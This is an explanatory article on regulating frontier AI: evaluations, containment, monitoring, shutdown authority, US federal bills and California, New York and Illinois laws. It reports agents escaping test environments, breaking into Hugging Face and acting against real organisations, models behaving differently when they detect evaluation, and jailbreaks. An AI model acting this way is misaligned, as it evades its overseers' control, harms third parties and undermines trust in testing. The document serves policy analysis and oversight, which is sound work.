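# Guardrails for frontier AI: secure testing, monitoring and human control as a regulatory approach

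## What guardrails for frontier AI are

Guardrails for frontier AI are the legal, organisational and technical requirements meant to keep frontier models from causing severe harm. The word can refer to a barrier between a test machine and the internet, or to a law backed by fines. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people use them to write software, look things up and carry out research. Many now run as agents, working through a task over many steps with software and other tools.

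Guardrails are rules that would require developers (the companies that train frontier models) to test their models securely, monitor them in use and make sure people can stop them. Much other AI regulation applies to a particular use, such as policing or running a power grid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that rules about uses leave a gap. A general-purpose model ends up in many products and with users whom nobody can list in advance, and criminals and hostile governments do not answer to any industry's regulator. The paper therefore called for some rules to apply to the model itself and to the company that makes it.

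### From training to release

Training begins with a large collection of text, code and other data. The model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, and the training software adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough rounds, the model can translate, program and answer chemistry questions without separate training for each. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation. But particular skills can appear abruptly, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, although researchers dispute how abrupt the jumps are. A developer therefore cannot infer a model's dangerous capabilities, the abilities that could enable severe harm, from the size of the training run.

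The amount of computation used in training is still the easiest property of a model for regulators to measure in advance. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training uses more than a set amount, and the 2023 paper mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a figure that probably exceeded every model of the time. Above the threshold, a government could require the developer to register the training run, assess its risks beforehand and protect the model against theft. The strictest version would require a licence to train the model at all.

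A second phase, post-training, turns the raw predictor into a product. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. A growing share of capability improvements now comes from this phase, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review. That is a reason to place a safety check in the middle of training as well as at the start. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's ideal is the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those nuclear operators prepare, but it conceded that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

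Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers might check whether the model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people instructing it. A rule on evaluations would specify which tests a developer must run, whether outsiders take part, and what happens after a bad result. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that, depending on the results, a model could be released without restrictions, released with safeguards such as refusal training, or not released.

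A developer's staff usually work with a model well before its public release. A rule modelled on ordinary product law would miss this internal deployment, because product law mostly applies from the point of sale. The 2023 paper noted that internal use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observed in September 2026 that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, whereas the risk depends on how developers use and govern them internally. It recommended giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Some companies already accept the need for safeguards before release in extreme cases. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability,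 whatever the plans for release.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on computers it controls and let customers use it through a chatbot or a programming interface, so it can monitor use and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the parameters, making an open-weight model that anyone can run or change and nobody can recall. Release is the natural point to require a deployment licence, comparable to the approval a drug needs before sale. But the model's abilities keep changing after release, as customers retrain it on their own data, connect it to new tools and find better ways of prompting it. Users discovered, for instance, that asking a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. A safety assessment from release day can therefore go out of date, so rules at this last stage would require fresh assessments and incident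 reports, which tell a public authority when a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

### Misuse, loss of control and theft

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. Regulators worry most about help with biological or chemical weapons and large cyberattacks, because a model could give many people an ability that few now have. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get around the refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. Better refusals would not entirely solve the problem, because a request to find a flaw in software looks much the same whether it comes from an engineer who wants to fix it or an attacker who wants to exploit it.

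Loss of control occurs when an AI system itself acts outside its authorised limits and people cannot readily stop it. Definitions differ in which incidents they count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it broadly as "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes evasion of a developer's controls and autonomous acts that would be theft or extortion if a person committed them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents evaded such controls when they got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as the company acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Under a stricter definition, whether this was loss of control would depend on how quickly people could have stopped the agents once they noticed.

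Theft matters because a model is expensive to make but cheap to run. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so few organisations could build one, but far more could have used a stolen copy. A thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor how the thief uses it. Copies spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. Theft can also happen before release, possibly before the developer has added any safeguards, which is the main argument for imposing security rules during training.

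AI raises many other concerns, such as biased decisions and disinformation. The 2023 paper treats frontier regulation as one of a wider set of policies and leaves most of those concerns to the others.

### Secure testing, monitoring and human control

A secure test has to be informative without itself causing harm. These aims conflict because, to learn the most that a model can do, testers remove some of its safeguards and give it realistic tools, which is also how someone would make it dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had been running cyber evaluations with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026 it ran a security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained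 the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Guidance on containment has begun to settle. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools, give it few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and rehearse the emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely solely on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. Containment does not ensure that a test gives reliable results, which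 is the other half of the definition. Some models can tell when they are being evaluated and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A test of such a model may mislead even if it is perfectly contained.

Monitoring means examining what a model does while it runs. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. It looks for mistakes and for unauthorised actions or strategies. When it finds one, it triggers an automatic block or calls in a human reviewer.

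Human control is the ability to act on what monitoring reveals. It requires the technical means to stop a model and someone with the authority to order it. OpenAI has said that its research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, overseen by a board committee. Perhaps the most contested question in the debate is whether a government should also hold a power to stop, meaning legal authority to delay, restrict or halt a model's release or use.

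### A road with no edges

An engineer can place a guardrail on a mountain road because they know where the road goes and where the drop is. The makers of a general-purpose AI model do not know everything it can do or every purpose people will use it for, so they cannot say in advance where all the guardrails should go. *AI Guardrails*, a study by safety engineers at York announced in the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), questions the metaphor's suggestion that AI safety is a matter of finding the edge and putting up a barrier.

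The objection seems strongest against technical guardrails such as filters that block listed topics. It is weaker against rules for developers, because a company follows fairly predictable steps from training to release, and a regulator can require checks between them. Still, the York engineers' alternatives are more useful than the metaphor, and both come from older branches of safety engineering.

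One approach is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection because any of them may fail. A chemical plant, for example, has alarms, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and a wall to catch spills. AI developers have adopted the same approach. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes them combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. Suppose a harmful request has to get past refusal training, a filter and a monitor, and each misses one attempt in ten. If the misses are independent, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But if any disguise that fools one layer also fools the others, one in ten succeeds, and layers built from similar AI models may well fail on the same requests.

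The other alternative, the hierarchy of risk controls, ranks measures by how little they depend on everyone behaving well. The best option is to remove the hazard. If that isn't possible, engineers substitute something less dangerous, then add physical barriers, then rely on procedures and training, and use protective equipment only as a last resort. For a frontier model, removal might mean leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, and substitution might mean using a narrower model for the job. A test machine with no network connection is a barrier. Usage policies and instructions to the model belong near the bottom, which is consistent with the Australian advice against relying on them. However, measures at the top can also remove useful abilities, since a model that knows nothing about software flaws cannot help anyone fix them.

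### From a 2023 proposal to the disputes of 2026

In a white paper published in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulation for the next generation of AI models. They did not think existing models had capabilities dangerous enough to meet their own definition. They called for a process for setting safety standards, enough reporting for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to secure compliance. Compliance measures could range from voluntary certification, through fines, to licences, which they considered warranted only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the models of the day. They were confident that self-regulation would fall short, but unsure about much else, including how to stop the industry from capturing its regulator. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for general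 readers, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion about these ties "healthy".

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which the UK government published just before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit that autumn, sets out nine practices. They include outside testing, protection of model parameters, channels for reporting vulnerabilities and monitoring for misuse. The most ambitious is "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer specifies in advance the level of risk that would require new safeguards and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready. The government called the list a potential menu and stressed that it was not mandating any combination of the practices.

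Companies chose which guardrails to adopt. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish safety frameworks, their written plans for finding and managing severe risks. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of these documents. Britain's institute tested models before release, but it had no legal power to demand access and depended on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warned in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this access had come under threat.

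The incidents of summer 2026 made it harder to put off deciding whether guardrails should be compulsory, but they did not produce agreement. In August, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models and kept it voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Britain's AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, but that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. By contrast, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called in December for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for an externally controlled "safety brake" on high-consequence systems. Bills before the US Congress and laws in several states also address the question.

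People take four positions on these proposals. Supporters of government testing and approval want a public authority to examine the most capable models before release and hold back any it finds too dangerous. Supporters of published safety plans would leave the choice of safeguards largely to developers but require them to publish their plans, report incidents and let independent auditors check their claims. A third group prefers voluntary commitments and existing law, arguing that fixed mandates would become outdated and slow useful work, and that courts and agencies can already act against real harm. The last group wants to limit the pace of development because it doubts that testing and monitoring can keep up with models that improve this quickly.

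## Government testing and approval before release

One argument for government approval is that even a well-meaning company can have a commercial reason to release a model too early, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a finished model with some worrying test results, and two rivals are about to release theirs. Three more months of safety work would cost it $500 million in lost sales. Its staff think there is a 1 in 100 chance that releasing now would cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and that the extra work would remove the danger. The expected harm from releasing now is therefore $1 billion, twice the cost of waiting. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss from the disaster is only $100 million, and on a purely commercial calculation it should release.

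These figures are made up, but the problem can arise even if no one is reckless, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition makes it worse. Much of the $500 million would go to rivals, so society loses less from the delay than the company does. If the rivals' models are just as dangerous, one company's restraint may add very little safety. A rule that applies to all of them removes much of the penalty for waiting. Microsoft, which sells AI itself, made a similar point when it described companies and countries "running a race that has no clear finish line". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, welcomed the largest developers' calls for regulation but wanted the law to bind every company. He cited social media as a precedent, arguing that Congress had failed by letting the companies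 regulate themselves.

None of this shows that a government has to approve each model. It could instead require developers to publish their test results and let them decide whether to release. Supporters of approval reply that the people who bear the risk should have a say, through their government, in how much is acceptable. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Governments also know things that companies don't. Judging whether a model's advice would really help someone build a biological weapon depends partly on secret knowledge of how past weapons programmes worked, and Microsoft gives government expertise and sensitive data as reasons for governments to test the most advanced models directly.

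The argument for government approval before release is weaker if the authority is slow or understands the models less well than their developers do. Opponents also stress that approval would delay products and reduce competition.

### One model, from notification to appeal

The American proposals differ, but an imaginary model can pass through a process assembled from their parts. Call the model Heron.

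The process starts during training. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, set its compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count included the original run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). When Heron's training is about to cross that threshold, its developer notifies a regulator in the Commerce Department, so the regulator learns of the model months before any customer does.

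The SAFE AI Act, another House proposal, would place government evaluators inside the company. In this example, two evaluators work there and must finish testing Heron before the company's engineers start using it to write code, because the bill covers internal deployment. They test the version the company plans to sell and a version without refusal training, which shows what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could get from it. In one test, people with no biology training plan a laboratory procedure that is harmless but about as difficult as a dangerous one. They get 15% of the steps right with a search engine, 18% with the commercial version of Heron, and 40% with the unrestricted version. The government's standard allows a rise of no more than five percentage points over the search engine score.

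The commercial version passes but the unrestricted one fails, so the decision depends on how well the safeguards will hold. The regulator might reasonably allow the company to run Heron on its own servers but forbid it to publish the model's parameters, since anyone who downloaded them could remove the refusals with further training.

If the regulator reaches no decision, a licensing law prevents the developer from releasing the model, while a law that gives the regulator only a power to block allows the release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's review of one proposed framework, shows how much this default can matter. The review, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a framework that required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could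 not block a model, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore ensure testing before release only if CAISI had the staff and tools to evaluate every frontier model on time.

Suppose the regulator approves Heron with conditions. The company must keep a biology filter running, check the identity of customers who want fewer restrictions, report any serious failure of the filter, and return for new tests if it substantially modifies the model. Microsoft favours this sort of graduated response, with legislators authorising a series of measures in advance. The first would be demands for information, further testing, monitoring and conditions on deployment. Restrictions on computing power, or stronger public control, would follow only if those were not enough.

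The company accepts the filter but appeals against the ban on publishing the parameters. Its lawyers say that the stand-in procedure was easier than the real one, so the test exaggerated the danger. In the version that US senators discussed in September 2026, this appeal would go to a federal court. Under American administrative law, judges usually ask whether an agency stayed within its powers and gave reasons that the evidence supports, so they would probably not rerun the experiment. A regulator with a published numerical standard could defend its decision fairly easily, while one that acted on a general sense of danger might lose. Some of the evidence would be classified, so the company might have to argue against material that its staff could not see. A developer with a good case might still give in, because a court case can take longer than a model stays competitive.

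### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that contain much of this process. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to establish a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who does the testing and on how much the government decides in advance.

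| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who sets the standard | The government | The Commerce regulator | No binding federal safety standard |
| Does release need approval? | Models must meet the standard, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Yes, through a licence | No licence, but the government can block dangerous models |

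The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on testing. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft was out by 4 December. The bill would back its requirements with civil penalties and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The draft also contains liability rules and limits on the rate of development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy said, more mildly, that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use, and that states such as Utah should have room to add their own safeguards.

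It is the only one of the three for which Hashim and colleagues describe tests before internal deployment. Testing that early matters because a licence required only for public release would have come too late to prevent July's break-in at Hugging Face. Even a rule on internal deployment might not have prevented it, since the harm happened during an evaluation, so a law also needs to say how developers must contain the models they are testing. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, drew that conclusion about the July version of the bill and pressed for new language on containment.

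The MONITOR Act has the strictest approval requirement. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, so no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would examine developers' models and safety claims. This would spare the government from hiring hundreds of specialists, but a private assessment industry would have to be built, and assessors who want repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that there are only about five frontier developers, and suggested that with so few, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent.

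The revised FRONTIER Act leaves the most to developers. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the July version with Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* gave that version's purpose as federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by strong enforcement. The July bill required any developer that trained a model above the compute threshold to submit transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The bill also included emergency powers and overrode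 state law in three areas. The new version no longer displaces stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan has said that they are still talking.

The July text also describes the regulator's duties in more detail than it describes the regulator. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, a single line in the definitions created the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That official had to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verification organisations, police their conflicts of interest, decide when to revoke a licence, and define a substantial modification. Any of the three bills would give its regulator a similar amount of work.

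Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three. They seem right about testing, because government staff would see the model themselves, and earlier. The comparison is closer on release. Under MONITOR, a regulator could withhold the licence if it had doubts, whereas under SAFE the Commerce Secretary would have to decide to stop a model that appeared to meet the standard, perhaps over a large company's objections. A law could combine SAFE's evaluators with MONITOR's licence, but none of the three does.

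In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which is based on Reuters reporting. The bill would also have let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Unlike the three December bills, it would have overridden state AI laws. The main dispute was over who should run the tests, and Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts.

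Twenty advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to try to influence the negotiations. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluation before internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further, but they did not ask for a licence. By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

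None of these proposals is close to becoming law. SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the other two have none. If a bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but the president can still veto a bill.

### Agreeing on what counts as dangerous

Heron's evaluators could test against the limit of five percentage points. No such limit exists in reality, and choosing one may be harder than deciding who runs the test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, starts with this problem. It argues that regulators cannot set requirements, and examiners cannot enforce them, until there is a common scale of hazards.

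The scale would resemble the ones the US government already uses for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop it with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, specify the safeguards each level requires, check the levels against real incidents, and publish them within six months. On this scale, Heron might rank high for biology and low for hacking. Its developer would then need strong protection against theft and a well-tested biology filter, but might not need elaborate cyber controls.

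Federal examiners would work permanently inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. Their remit would cover national security but exclude content moderation and business decisions, which addresses a common concern that officials inside AI companies might start dictating what models say. The framework does not specify whether examiners could delay a commercial release. Its requirements are firmer for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, which would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use. Contractors that conceal serious risks would face penalties.

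Six months is a short time for so many agencies to reach agreement. It may be feasible for hazards they already understand, such as a model's help with known pathogens. Loss of control is harder, because a scale would have to rank models partly by what they tend to do unprompted, and the agencies have far less experience with such behavior than with pathogens or reactors.

Microsoft's proposal would require government testing for fewer models. It would combine a company's own evaluations, independent assessment by qualified outsiders, and government testing for the most consequential risks, with more outside scrutiny as risk rises. Only models at what Microsoft calls the "true frontier" would have to go through government testing before release, because their abilities may be new and nobody has yet had time to understand the risks. This would keep the number of tests small enough for a public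 agency to manage and let a government concentrate its experts on those models. However, companies slightly behind the leaders, which might sometimes include Microsoft, could avoid the heaviest scrutiny. Microsoft says governments should build on practices already emerging in industry but keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. It also wants countries to recognise one another's assessments where their methods are equivalent, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every market.

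### What Britain lacks

Britain is no closer to this system than the United States, even though it has had its AI Security Institute since 2023. The Commons committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, explains that the institute is not a regulator and still depends on developers' goodwill, so nothing guarantees that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a developer about safety.

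The committee lists ten gaps, most of which would apply to Heron if its developer were British. There is no official definition of which harms and risks are acceptable, so evaluators would have no standard for passing or failing the model. The institute has no statutory right to examine it, and nobody has to verify the company's safety claims independently. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment are insufficient. The company does not have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents afterwards, and ministers lack the power to restrict or halt deployment. If the company published Heron's parameters, the safeguards against an irreversible release would also be inadequate. People harmed by the model might struggle to obtain redress, and employees who warned the public would have too little protection.

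The committee recommends action on all ten, but it doesn't think one kind of law will be enough. It suggests that five approaches may be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It asks the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. Select committees can only make recommendations, so ministers must now decide how to respond.

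The committee makes an economic argument, while the American sponsors emphasise danger. It says Britain will not get the full benefit of AI unless people trust the technology, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. But those figures estimate the gain from using AI, not how much of that gain depends on regulation. Businesses might adopt a useful product whether or not a regulator had approved it.

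A more awkward problem is that, as the committee acknowledges, most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside the reach of British law. Britain could forbid a foreign company to offer Heron to British customers, but it could not send examiners to California without American cooperation or stop the company from using the model there. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' parameters, and refusing approval in Britain would do little about a model that people can already download. This is presumably why the committee wants a convention, and it has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

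### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress had passed the same law in June 2025, most of it would only now be taking effect, after the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

A law can remain relevant despite a long phase-in. The rules would apply to whatever models existed when they took effect, and a standard written in terms of harm, like the limit on how much Heron could help a novice, doesn't depend on how a particular model works. The delay is dangerous partly because no rules apply in the meantime, and partly because the tests may become outdated. An examiner might learn little about a team of agents in late 2028 from an evaluation designed for a chatbot in 2027.

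Supporters can point out that the work takes time. The regulator has to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they would inspect, build secure computers for the tests, and consult on standards that will have to withstand a court challenge. Rushing could produce a bad standard that is hard to replace. The emergency power is meant to provide cover in the meantime. Jacobs also says her bill can adapt as the technology changes, and Beyer is still inviting comments on the text, so the timetable may get shorter.

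The emergency power is useful only if the Secretary knows that a model is dangerous. Until the evaluators arrive, the Secretary would have to learn this from voluntary tests, reports under state laws, whistleblowers or the developer, and so might have no way of knowing that Heron should be stopped, despite having the legal power to stop it from the first day. It might be better to give evaluators access and require incident reports within a few months, since neither needs a finished safety standard, and to introduce formal approval later. The six-month deadline in the hazard-scale framework suggests that at least some people with a similar aim think the standards need not take 18 months either. But that deadline is for publishing the levels, and a regulator would still need people to enforce them.

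## Company safety plans, published and checked by outsiders

A developer's own engineers know its model best because they trained it, watched it fail in testing and built its safeguards. A new government office would need years to learn as much. Even the engineers disagree about which tests and safeguards work, so officials who wrote detailed rules today could easily choose the wrong ones. Supporters of published safety plans conclude that the law should require each developer to publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it and report serious incidents, while outsiders check the developer's claims.

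*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach, known as "trust but verify". A state working group wrote the report after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the approach at greater length. One of that report's writers now works for Anthropic and another for the California agency that receives companies' reports.

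The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. If a state had passed a detailed law in 2023, when most people knew AI through chatbots, the law might well have required tests of what a chatbot would tell users but not covered teams of agents inside the developer's network. But a state that waited until such agents had caused harm would have left people unprotected in the meantime.

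A disclosure law is supposed to ease the dilemma by giving officials plans, test summaries and incident reports, which they can use as evidence to write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* makes a similar case for starting with structured transparency. If such a law yields little evidence, it fails by its supporters' own standard, even if it does no harm.

### Inside a safety framework

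A typical safety framework starts with a short list of hazards. For each one, the developer defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model would become much more dangerous. It tests the model against the threshold during training and again before release. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards, usually stronger protection against theft and tighter limits on what users can do with the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer is supposed to wait.

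As of December 2025, Anthropic's framework had two thresholds for weapons of mass destruction. A model would cross the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It would cross the higher one if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical". Reaching a threshold can lead a company to hold back its own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

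But the frameworks vary considerably. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of them. All included safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven committed the developer to tests designed to draw out the model's full capabilities. Amazon and xAI said when they would hold back a release, but not when they would stop building a model. Few frameworks listed loss of control as a hazard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

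Thresholds also differ in how easily an outsider could check them. Microsoft used qualitative ones, such as "meaningful uplift" to a person with a given level of training, because the science is young and the company wanted flexibility. Experts could disagree, however, about whether help was "meaningful". xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores, which are easier to verify, but a model can pass a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

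Under these frameworks, the company settles such disagreements. Boards and outside evaluators may oversee the process, but no public authority has to agree that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. The state laws leave that decision with the company.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass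 destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Heron, the imaginary model that went through government approval in the previous section, would go through a simpler process under SB 53. Its developer would first publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds and safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of internal deployment. The company would have to review the framework every year. It could change the framework at any time, but would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

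The company could release Heron without permission, but on or before the release date it would have to publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders had taken part. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to keep the full text for five years. It would also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. It would have to report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general could seek a fine if the company broke its own framework or made misleading statements about its compliance.

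New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk. But New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This small difference in wording could matter if the state sues a company over a vague framework. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

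Illinois is the only one of the three to require an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

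| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
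| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

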